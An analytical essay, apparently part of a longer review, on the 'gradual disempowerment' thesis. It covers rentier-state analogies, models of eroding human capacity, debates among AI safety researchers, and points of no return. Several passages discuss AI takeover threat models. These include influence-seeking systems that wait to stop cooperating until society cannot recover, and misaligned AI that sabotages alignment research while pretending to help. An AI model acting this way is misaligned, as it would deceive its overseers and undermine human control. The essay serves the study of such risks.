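Some governments already live on money their citizens did not earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual example is a country that sells oil abroad. The economist Hossein Mahdavy observed in 1970 that such governments don't need to tax their people and so gain independence from them, an idea later writers summed up as "no representation without taxation".

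Kulveit and colleagues make the comparison with oil states only briefly, whereas *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) is a series of essays based on it. The title adapts the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse than others. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to stop investing in people, just as some oil states neglect schools that would not help them pump more oil. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and oil eventually runs out. They focus on powerful people and organisations that benefit from AI, while Kulveit and colleagues think even these could eventually lose control.

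Oil states differ widely in how they treat their citizens. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, both then kept the same ruler for decades, and both later received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty while the president's circle kept the money. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a tax on AI use, is therefore wrong to list Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

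Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Oman's rulers faced an organised mass movement trying to overthrow them, and they used oil money to win over the population. Eibl and Hertog then tested this explanation on countries around the world. In oil states that faced such a movement, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than in oil states that did not, although the results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements did not have the same effect, probably because better public services do little to satisfy people who want their own country.

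The Omani case partly supports the argument about AI. Oman's rulers became generous when they needed the public not to join a revolution. If AI-run security forces could defeat any uprising, rulers would no longer need even that. But Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last once they exist, because cutting them gives the opposition a cause. Omanis also gained health care and schooling without gaining much say in government. An AI-funded state could likewise keep its people comfortable and powerless, which Kulveit and colleagues would still count as disempowerment.

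The evidence on democracy is more disputed. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power. No country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. But the effect seems to date only from around the 1970s, and researchers disagree about its cause. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that the political curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may even have helped some newer democracies survive. They point out that the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources while staying democratic.

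Norway is the best-known exception. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it saved much of the revenue in a public fund. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show what resource wealth does. Drago and Laine answered with research on how a state's sources of revenue shape its institutions. The objection is a good one for Norway and Congo, but it is much weaker for Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which Eibl and Hertog chose because they had so much in common.

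The research suggests that AI revenue could make existing dictatorships harder to remove. It gives less reason to expect established democracies to collapse, and most of the richest countries will be democracies when they begin to automate.

The money might also never reach the government. Oil lies under a country's own soil, but a British company may rent its AI from an American one. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models Britain, ordinary corporation tax collects almost nothing from the lasting profits of AI, because companies deduct the licence fees they pay to use it. Without a levy on AI revenue or on the money leaving the country, the government would lose its wage taxes and gain no income comparable to oil revenue.

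*Position* recommends that governments pass AI taxes early, before they lose the incentive to use the money for their citizens. These taxes would help pay for schools and benefits, but they are also the kind of income that makes a government less dependent on its citizens for revenue. Much would depend on whether citizens had a firm legal claim to the money or only a benefit that each new government could cut.

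### Duvenaud's later version

Duvenaud, a computer science professor at the University of Toronto who once led a team at the AI company Anthropic, restated the case in a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025 and released the following January. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He thinks Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth.

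Economists often object that even if machines do everything better, people should still find work at some wage, because machines are best used where their advantage is greatest. Duvenaud accepted this in principle but said that employing people would be more trouble than it was worth, just as companies do not want to hire twelve-year-olds even for a dollar an hour. He said that a hospital that let a human operate would eventually seem reckless.

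Duvenaud also argued that governments might actively restrict freedom. If most people live on a basic income, the main way to get more money is to persuade the government to favour one's own group. Citizens without jobs would have plenty of time to protest and AI to help them. The state could not tolerate the protests if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing else to do, and it would no longer need these people to be free to travel to work. Duvenaud admitted that groups would compete less fiercely if people could get the total payment raised for everyone.

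The host, Rob Wiblin, asked why people would lose out if they owned the AI systems and collected the profits. Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He also conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how humans would fail to keep a small share of the income forever. A small share of an enormous economy could support everyone in luxury, so the case for extinction or poverty is weaker than the case for lost influence.

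Duvenaud expects a long period in which people live in luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. The danger comes when land or energy runs short, because a family on an acre might then look criminally wasteful when the same resources could run millions of digital minds. Wiblin suggested that by then humans and machines would have agreed to reserve part of the Earth for people, since space offers far more room. Duvenaud asked who would make that agreement. Monkeys in a forest next to a city may be safe if one government decides to protect them, but not if each new householder can clear a little more.

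AI that faithfully served ordinary people could warn them of all this and help them organise. Duvenaud called this the biggest reason for hope, but he worried that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to cooperate, as with the world wars, and that governments may not let citizens have AI that is good at organising against the government. He did not claim to know which side would win. But Wiblin's summary puts Duvenaud's probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 per cent. That figure covers more than gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a gradual weakening followed by some faster loss of power, such as a coup.

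### A model of shrinking capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate when people lose their influence. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slower, larger risks. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select news to hold people's attention make this habit worse. Governments devote their money and experts to emergencies, hand more decisions to AI because it is faster, and gradually lose the staff who could have questioned its advice. Meanwhile, the AI systems keep following the values that were current when someone specified them.

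The central equation concerns human capacity *C*, an institution's ability to challenge and change what AI recommends:

next year's *C* = this year's *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*)

Here *D* is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and *U* is 1 if the institution's own capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. An institution that delegates every decision and leaves its capacity unused loses 17 per cent of that capacity each year. It has less than half left after four years and about 6 per cent after fifteen. An institution that delegates half its decisions and keeps using its capacity loses 4 per cent a year and has 54 per cent left after fifteen years.

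Sahoo assumes that once capacity falls below a certain level, recovery becomes impractical because rebuilding costs too much compared with using the AI. In the model, capacity reaches this level after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 years if it declines more slowly and 8 to 12 if it declines faster. Combining formal rights to challenge AI decisions with rules that reserve some attention for important problems delays this to between 25 and 35 years.

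Every version reaches the threshold, which Sahoo takes as a sign that the conclusion is robust. But the equation has no term for training or rebuilding, so capacity can never rise, and any institution that keeps delegating will eventually cross the threshold whatever rates one chooses. The equation therefore leaves out the question in dispute, which is whether institutions would rebuild their skills once they noticed the loss.

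The evidence for the rates is also thin. Sahoo takes them from studies of outsourcing, privatised prisons and individual skills, including a paper on memory. According to its title, verbal short-term memory does not decay with time. His historical test is American federal spending on prevention, which he reports fell by 39 per cent between 2007 and 2024, from 150 to 92 billion dollars, and did not recover after the financial crisis. He also gives the 2007 figure as about 86 per cent of all federal spending, which cannot be right, because the government spent trillions that year. Sahoo acknowledges that the test covers only one country, and that the model leaves out sudden political change and people who stir up outrage on purpose. The model clearly describes how such a decline could work, but its dates deserve little weight.

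### Proposed responses

Kulveit and colleagues propose starting by measuring how much influence people have. They suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the share of popular books and films that people create, and the complexity of new laws. These are proxies, so they can miss a loss of influence. For example, a parliament could pass simple laws that leave all the important details to an AI system.

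They also want to limit AI's influence directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems from owning property, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise human work. The more these measures cost, the more companies will try to avoid them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind the others. The authors therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

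Other proposals would make people more effective. Democratic procedures could become faster, AI delegates could represent individual citizens in negotiations too quick for them to follow, and better forecasting could show voters where a policy leads. Duvenaud mentioned a related project to train language models only on texts from before a date such as 1950 and test how well they predict what happened next. If they did well, people might trust similar models' forecasts more. Wiblin's summary also lists an index of disempowerment and Workshop Labs, a project that would let people own digital copies of their expertise and so remain useful for longer.

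Sahoo would protect some human capacity even where it is inefficient. Agencies that work on prevention would have budgets that could not be diverted to emergencies, and people would have to deliberate over the most important decisions themselves, so that they did not forget how. An air force accepts a similar inefficiency when it makes its pilots fly by hand now and then. It is unclear whether a government would keep accepting it for decades with a more automated rival next door.

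Kulveit and colleagues also call for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems working for human ends. They say nobody yet has a convincing picture of what success would look like. They believe intervention is still possible, but they write in their summary that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

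## The case that erosion is not a separate danger

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if every AI system did what its developers intended. Several AI researchers accept much of their account of institutions but doubt this conclusion. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the review of principal-agent research and has studied how AI could help a small group stage a coup, made the fullest case against it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025). He wrote the piece after spending a couple of days with their paper, and Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, describes it as rough notes testing the edges of the thesis.

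Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the thesis either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. In the first case the underlying danger is misalignment. In the second, some people keep their influence, so humanity as a whole has not lost it. He knew of no version that avoided both and was about as likely as a takeover by power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup. One of the paper's authors replied that a danger can be worth considering without being as likely as those two. Davidson agreed and qualified his summary.

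### Income without wages

Davidson accepts that wages could disappear. But the money firms stop paying workers would then go to the firms' owners, who are people, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of the computing power, since anyone could run more copies, and the systems would have nothing left to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax over half of it and give the money to people.

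This argument is about people as a group. Suppose 100 people share all wages equally, and ten of them own 90 per cent of the capital. The other ninety own the rest. AI then replaces all the workers and makes the economy ten times larger:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 0 |
| Income of the ten | 42 | 900 |
| Income of the ninety | 58 | 100 |

People still receive all the income, and even the ninety are richer than before, but the ninety's share has fallen from 58 to 10 per cent. Davidson expects something like this and calls it power concentration. He thinks the paper's most convincing contribution is to explain how it could happen without anybody plotting to seize power.

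Kulveit replied that it is hard to invest in a whole economy while technology is transforming it, and that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. Davidson pointed out that property already depends on the state. One of Kulveit's coauthors answered that a worker can still earn a living after losing his savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, questions whether ownership brings control, and thinks the economist Tyler Cowen wrongly assumed that it does. Like Critch, Mowshowitz expects competition to push owners to let their AI systems act unsupervised. But as Davidson noted, an owner who never intervenes can still collect the profits if the AI hands them over, and an AI that kept the money would be misaligned.

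A slow loss of human influence would explain inequality more easily than extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who criticised the paper in comments on its online summary, put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1 per cent of world output. Another commenter objected that living as comfortably as people do today would take nearly all of today's output. But today's output would be only 1 per cent of an economy a hundred times larger.

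### Money and culture

Davidson thinks that if people keep their money, they will probably keep their influence over culture. AI may produce most films, articles and songs, but people will decide which ones to pay for. Some people will fall for addictive or manipulative material, but they will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are doing well.

Kulveit objected that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He gave the example of anonymous Twitter accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have almost no economic power, yet influence right-wing debate in America and even what billionaires think. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But one of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that many of those owners would be shareholders in companies competing for attention, and companies already publish clickbait.

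Another reader compared AI-made culture to the writings of Voltaire. The reader suggested that the French court read him despite his hostility to its privileges because no equally witty writer flattered the aristocracy. AI could end that scarcity. If one per cent of AI writers defended human interests, they might be as entertaining as the other 99 per cent, and people could choose the message they preferred. This is a good reply to the claim that volume will decide what people believe, but it is less helpful if people come to prefer ideas that harm them.

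### Leaders with honest advisers

Davidson finds it hardest to see how the people at the top would lose control. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, and he thinks dozens of people control them. If alignment works, these people can ask truthful AI advisers where their policies are heading. They would see their loss of power coming and have strong reasons to prevent it. Because they would deal with one another repeatedly, they could also punish anyone who broke an agreement, which would make cooperation easier.

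Greenblatt had already made a similar argument in his comments, and he did not think the leaders would need to cooperate. Board members who want to keep their power can ask an AI whether a proposed change would take it away, and vote against any change that would. He also relied on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with aligned AI can do whatever an equally capable misaligned AI could do to gain influence, so they should roughly keep the share of influence they started with.

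A further commenter on the paper named three conditions that would make total disempowerment unlikely:

- AI systems do not lie egregiously or tamper with measurements.
- AI systems do not get strong property rights until people are confident that the systems are aligned.
- No war breaks out that could destroy humanity or consume all its resources.

The commenter was not certain of the first condition, giving perhaps a 20 per cent chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme against them. But if all three conditions held, the commenter argued, owners and politicians could see what their AI systems were doing and stop anything obviously bad. One of the paper's authors answered that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the conditions completely failing. For example, companies can manipulate people without lying, and a chief executive who notices a harmful practice can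 end it in their own company but not among its competitors.

Kulveit disputed the idea that leaders control their institutions. Companies and governments develop and deploy most AI, so he expects it to serve these organisations rather than their leaders. Chief executives and prime ministers already spend much of their time doing what the institution requires, and receive money and status in return. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay likewise thought that people close to AI development partly deceive themselves about how much control they have over it.

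An AI adviser might therefore have divided loyalties. Kulveit imagined one telling a citizen that people are losing their influence and that only a massive reform of government can prevent this. The adviser then declines to help destabilise the government, since that would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead.

He also used the British monarchy to show how formal power can lose its substance. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its medieval predecessors collected money that the king could spend, but the present king has almost no say over the money. A reader answered that English kings did not lose their power without noticing. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. If AI followed this pattern, it would take over some countries by force and the others would give in, and that is much closer to a takeover story.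 The monarchy shows that a title can outlast its power, but not that rulers fail to notice they are losing it.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubted that leaders would ask the right questions or listen to the answers. He called this the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences will not make them wise. President Hugo Chávez of Venezuela could have consulted the best economists in the world, who would have warned him against price controls. American officials who prevented Covid testing early in the pandemic would probably have asked an AI about the standard procedure, or about how to avoid embarrassment. The AI could have answered either question truthfully without telling them to allow the tests.

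*The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a summary of a draft paper from 2025, describes eight ways people could lose control for good even if developers know how to build AI that shuts down when asked. Four people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* mentored the project. In one path, companies that ever switch off their AI lose to companies that never do. An honest adviser could explain this to every owner, and each might still keep the AI running. Other paths involve misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge, so the list also gives Davidson some support.

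### A tenfold guess

Davidson thinks total disempowerment with aligned AI is possible. He wrote a scenario to defend the idea and found it more convincing than he had expected. But he guesses such outcomes are a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

This is a personal guess, with no model or data behind it. It is also only a ratio, so someone who gives the more familiar catastrophes a 30 per cent chance would give this one 3 per cent, and someone who gives them 5 per cent would give it half a per cent. A commenter on the paper gave estimates that look much more pessimistic, with about 40 per cent for gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration with a loss of democracy, and perhaps 10 per cent for a direct AI takeover. The two views may be compatible, because the 40 per cent includes power concentration, which Davidson counts separately.

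### Whether partial alignment can last

Davidson's guess leaves out AI that is only partly aligned, meaning that it does not seek power but does not fully serve people either. It might do excellent work where people can check the results but neglect their interests elsewhere. Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive in this case, and finds it plausible but is not convinced.

Like Shulman, however, Davidson doubts that AI would stay partly aligned for long, because people would use it to improve alignment. Millions of systems could work on the problem, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If human influence took ten years to erode, each system could do more than a thousand years' worth of human thinking in that time. He expects systems aligned well enough to make some progress to produce better-aligned successors, which would make further progress.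 Systems that are not aligned well enough for that may sabotage the work while pretending to help, which is a takeover story.

A third possibility is that the systems collect good scores without caring whether the research succeeds, but hide nothing. Davidson thinks people would probably notice. He admits that partial alignment might persist anyway, for example if alignment becomes harder as AI grows more capable.

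One *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author thought safety would remain expensive even after researchers had solved alignment, because each new system would still have to be verified as safe. The co-author imagined two teams, each made up of people and AI. One team asks its AI for as much power as possible. The other asks for the same thing, provided that its human members stay in charge. The co-author expected the first team to win, and its human members to lose control.

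Greenblatt replied with a hypothetical race between two AI companies, A and B. Only B cares whether people stay in control, and it pauses for a month to work on alignment, with a 50 per cent chance of success. Before the pause, B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. To win after the pause, it needs a lead of more than one month, which it has in a third of cases. B therefore wins with aligned AI in one case out of six, compared with one in two if its AI had been aligned without any extra work.

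That is a large loss, but B suffers it only once. If safety left B 5 per cent further behind its rival every year, B would have less than half its original relative strength after 14 years and less than 8 per cent after 50. Greenblatt identified this as a central disagreement. He thought accepting a single loss could achieve a lot, while the author thought the losses would never stop. Greenblatt added that this race goes wrong because B fails to align its AI and A does not care about keeping control, which he did not count as gradual disempowerment.

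### Slow erosion as a cause of takeovers

Even if Davidson is right about how these stories end, slow erosion might make those endings more likely. One of the paper's authors said this was a large part of the reason for studying erosion. Arms races increase the risk of a takeover by making developers careless, and the author thought gradual disempowerment could increase it in a similar but more general way.

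A commenter on Davidson's notes observed that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if the economy still needed people. One of the paper's authors agreed, adding that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. A general with a robot army does not have to persuade soldiers to join a coup, and an AI seeking control has an easier task if it already runs the ports and power stations. Davidson could accept that replacing people with machines makes coups and AI takeovers easier without changing his main conclusion, because this argument does not require disempowerment to be a separate kind of catastrophe.

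### When handing over decisions is good

Davidson also objects that Kulveit and colleagues seem to treat every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he compares letting them keep the big decisions to leaving a ten-year-old in charge. If AI were well aligned and more capable, people might get more of what they want by handing over control, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. Collins would also like to see more decisions handed to AI. Many studies since the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954 have found that statistical prediction can beat human judgement in some fields. But Collins fears that competition could eventually leave people out altogether.

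One way to tell good delegation from disempowerment is to ask whether people would endorse it. In a 2025 profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, Cody Fenwick allows that people might flourish in a society run by benevolent AI, or decide that AI systems are worthy descendants. Fenwick sees the danger in an unintentional handover that few people would endorse. Mowshowitz makes much the same distinction, although he thinks even a planned handover would be very hard to get right.

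But endorsement is an unreliable test if AI has shaped the opinions of the people who give it. So it also helps to ask, as Sienicki and Sienicki do, whether those people could still reverse the arrangement. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* does not count even a very long period of automated organisations as permanent disempowerment if people could still coordinate to shut the systems down.

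Suppose two countries let AI run their electricity grids, and it runs both equally well. In the first, engineers could take over within a week, though bills would rise. In the second, nobody remembers how to run the grid, so switching off the AI would mean months without power. Both countries vote every year to keep the AI. Only the first has a real choice, although a visitor would see no difference between them.

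But some useful agreements work only if nobody can back out. For example, two rival states might let AI enforce a disarmament treaty, and the treaty would do little good if either state could switch off the enforcement. People could reasonably give up control in such a case if they understood the terms and could still change course in most other matters.

### What each side would have to give up

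Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit accepts that his thesis depends on misalignment if an aligned AI is one that does what humanity would want after ideal reflection. He denies that it depends on misalignment in a more ordinary sense, where an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without egregious mistakes. Davidson thinks AI aligned in this ordinary sense would already make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than power-seeking AI.

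To accept that slow erosion is a separate danger, Davidson and Greenblatt would have to give up the premise that well-informed owners and leaders can redirect their institutions. They might keep that premise for most institutions and still change their minds if staying in charge put people at a growing disadvantage. To accept that erosion is not a separate danger, Kulveit and his co-authors would have to give up the premise that institutions can escape everyone's control while their AI systems work as intended. They could still explain how most people could lose their influence to a few.

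The critics have the stronger case on whether everyone would lose control. The commenter who named the three conditions asked for a simple, plausible story in which AI ends up with the power and no shareholder, dictator or corrupt politician does. The replies offered general pressures instead. But Greenblatt did not think his argument should reassure the typical person, since the people who stayed in control might be very few.

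## Where the loss becomes permanent

Whoever ends up in control, a decline is an existential catastrophe only if people can never undo it. In a takeover story, the AI's victory makes the loss permanent. A slow-erosion story has no such event, so it needs another reason why people could not take back what they had given away.

### Three dates

Three dates can differ: when recovery becomes impossible, when people recognise this, and when the harm arrives. A man's cancer may become incurable in March without his feeling any different, show up on a scan in October and kill him two years later.

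Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that people planning careers in AI safety should care about the date when recovery becomes impossible. He describes three ways it could be too late even though AI has no political power. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals will soon release their own. In the second, weaker systems earn so much money across the economy that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow AI development. In the third, AI persuasion tools make public debate so tribal that governments cannot take the danger seriously.

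In some of these cases people could see the danger for years and still fail to stop it. Sahoo expects disempowerment to become visible only once nobody can reverse it, because each step will look like a sensible response to a technical problem.

Kokotajlo also quotes Toby Ord's advice to focus on the time when people can still act rather than the time when the disaster happens. This makes Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event look less strict. He calls the decisive moment "the point where we failed", and it could pass unnoticed. A slow-erosion story could have such a moment, when recovery becomes impossible.

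Christiano's two scenarios differ sharply in how clearly people recognize that things have gone wrong. In the "whimper" scenario of *What failure looks like*, there "may not be any discrete point" at which most people agree that they have. Many ordinary people sense that something is wrong but demand badly aimed reforms. Intellectuals disagree about whether things are bad, since people are getting richer and the pressure on governments resembles ordinary corporate lobbying. They can also reasonably ask whether the AI systems' goals are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Human control becomes less and less effective until none is left, and Christiano gives no date after which recovery becomes impossible.

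The bang scenario does have a threshold, the point after which society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems stop cooperating only once society has passed that point, so passing it helps cause the harm. They have to time this well, because if they move too early, people recover and get the warning they needed.

The sudden breakdown can also be bloodless. In Christiano's example, an automated army ignores an order. Its commanders panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same automated institutions. They discover only then that they have lost control, though they may have lost it years earlier.

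Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who lose their income also lose some of the leverage they could have used to defend their political rights, and that weaker rights then make it harder to win the income back. They call the resulting loss "effectively irreversible", but leave the question of where any threshold lies to future research.

The strength of such feedback determines whether it makes a loss permanent. Suppose people start with 100 units of influence and lose 10, and each unit lost leads to the loss of another half a unit. The further losses are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, which brings the total to 20. If each unit lost instead leads to the loss of another nine tenths, the total is 100, which is all the influence they had. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think the feedback exists but do not estimate how strong it is.

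### The MISTER scenario

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, damage builds up until a shock causes the collapse. She compares this to a boiling frog and illustrates it with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

The scenario is set in 2040, when AI runs everything from refrigerators to city services. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both democratic and authoritarian governments watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has proved inadequate, partly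 because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and once-minor AI errors spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

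Kasirzadeh calls the attack "the tipping point", but whether it is decisive depends on whether society could still have repaired itself. A healthier society might have repaired its grids and carried on, and in this one a bank failure a year later might have done the same damage.

Suppose that every year brings a 10 per cent chance of a shock large enough to cause collapse, and that rebuilding trust and backup systems takes five years. A society that starts rebuilding at once has a 59 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 5) of finishing before a shock hits. If the shock comes first, it is that society's point of no return. A society that can no longer rebuild has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty, but it passed its point of no return when it lost the ability to rebuild. The shock determines only when it collapses. The MISTER scenario fits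 either description, because Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the critical threshold.

The scenario also explains why civilisation would collapse better than why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed by disrupting economies everywhere. Connections explain why a disaster spreads, but they also let undamaged places send help, and the world economy recovered from Covid-19 within a few years. At the end of the scenario, recovery is extremely hard and irreversible collapse is possible, which is not enough to support the hypothesis.

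### Two lines that cross

A simple model illustrates how a point of no return could pass unnoticed. All its numbers are invented. A society's capacity to reverse course starts at 100 and falls by 5 per cent a year, as experienced officials retire and fewer people know how to manage without AI. The capacity it would need starts at 40 and rises by 2 a year, as more institutions come to depend on AI. After *t* years:

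available capacity = 100 × 0.95^*t*

needed capacity = 40 + 2*t*

| Year | Available | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 5 | 77.4 | 50 |
| 9 | 63.0 | 58 |
| 10 | 59.9 | 60 |
| 11 | 56.9 | 62 |
| 15 | 46.3 | 70 |

The lines cross at about year 10, but nothing visible happens then. Available capacity falls by 3.2 that year, slightly less than the year before, and people still have about 60 per cent of what they started with.

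The crossing date depends heavily on how fast available capacity falls. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, the lines cross at about year 6. At 3 per cent they cross at about year 13, and at 2 per cent at about year 16. A government that measured a fall of 3 per cent when the true figure was 5 would expect the crossing about three years too late.

The date also depends on who can act and what means they have. If a less automated ally could lend engineers and administrators worth 10 units of capacity, the lines would cross at about year 12. A minister who can cut the power to a data centre may still be able to act years after voters have lost all influence.

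Like Sahoo's equation, this model assumes a decline and leaves out rebuilding. If the society kept its capacity at 75 and its needs levelled off at 70, the lines would never cross. The model therefore gives reason to think that people could miss a point of no return if one existed, but not that one exists.

### Skills that do not come back by themselves

Capacity might fail to recover because people need some skill in order to regain the rest. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a model on this idea. Human skill *H* runs from 0 to 1 and changes at the rate

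α(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

Here *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate, α is the speed of learning, and β is the speed of forgetting. People learn only from the tasks they still do, and they learn slowly when they know little. They delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate.

In simulations, human skill stays above 0.80 as long as AI's ability, on the same scale, is below 0.80. Human skill settles at 0.59 when AI reaches 0.85, and at 0.16 when AI reaches 0.90. Park and colleagues conclude that removing the AI after such a collapse would bring almost no recovery within any period that institutions plan for.

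Their equation supports a weaker conclusion, that skill takes a long time to recover but isn't lost permanently. If people stop delegating altogether (*D* = 0), skill grows again even from nothing, just as children start without these skills and learn them if someone can teach them. Going from 0 to 0.9 takes about three times as long as going from 0.5 to 0.9. The number of years depends on α, which they estimated from school test scores in 15 countries and could pin down only to within a factor of about five.

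The threshold is doubtful too. Park and colleagues place it at about 0.85 and measure AI's ability by comparing its scores on four tests with those of human experts. GPT-4 crossed the threshold by that measure in March 2023, which would mean that professional skills have been heading for collapse ever since. Test scores are probably a poor guide to how much work AI can take over, since GPT-4 did well on the American bar exam but could not have run a law firm.

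There is better evidence that people lose skills in the first place. Park and colleagues cite a study of doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Their detection rate was 21 per cent lower when they worked without it again, but this does not show whether the loss lasts.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a similar model that shows more clearly how the loss could be reversed. The model has hysteresis, which means that removing a cause does not undo its effect. In the model, once human skill drops below a certain level, it keeps falling even without AI, but apprenticeships and deliberate retraining can lift it back above that level. A loss that does not reverse itself may therefore still be reversible through deliberate effort, and it is permanent only if it also leaves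 nobody able and willing to make that effort.

Preventing the loss looks easier than reversing it. In simulations by Park and colleagues, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI left them with 92 per cent more skill than they would otherwise have had.

### Small steps

People who know that a point of no return lies somewhere ahead may still pass it, because no single step seems to matter. The sorites paradox starts from the premise that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else. It seems to follow that someone could remove nearly every grain and still have a heap. Similarly, handing one more decision to AI never seems to turn a self-governing society into a powerless one.

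However, the lines in the model above cross at a definite time, and people miss it only because they cannot measure the lines well enough. That boundary is hidden, whereas the heap's is vague, because no fact settles exactly when the sand stops being a heap.

Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer (1990) illustrates another reason to keep going. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he can try out all the settings, and then he must either stay at his current one or move up by one and receive $10,000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. Each step up seems to earn him $10,000 for no extra pain. After 1,000 steps he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly return it all to be back at zero.

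The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem as a series of choices that each seem to serve a person's concerns well but together serve them badly. Choosing a limit in advance may not solve this. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) explains that the reasons for choosing a particular number are often too vague to forbid going slightly over it. For example, if a country decided that AI should write no more than 30 per cent of its court judgments, nobody could explain why 31 per cent would be wrong.

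Quinn's puzzle depends on the man never being able to turn the dial back down, which Quinn simply stipulates. The analogy is limited because a slow-erosion story has to show that lost human influence can't be recovered.

The self-torturer also gets all the money and suffers all the pain, so he only has to make a plan and keep to it. Firms and governments each gain from their own delegation but share the harm with everyone else. The University of Reading article extends the puzzle to groups with an example from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in which he drives a gas-guzzling car for fun and does the climate no meaningful harm. Unlike the self-torturer, a group of such drivers needs an agreement that stops its members from cheating.

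Steps towards delegation also vary much more than the settings on the dial. People could hand over a payroll, which is a small step, and still refuse to hand over a nuclear arsenal. But the man has one advantage over a society, because he can try setting 1,000 before he commits himself, while nobody can try out the future to find out whether it is worth having.

### Low influence and lost influence

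Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have from whether they could regain what they have lost. In 1942 the French had little say in how their country was run, but recovered it within a few years. In the crossing-lines model, people in year 10 still have most of their capacity but can no longer reverse course.

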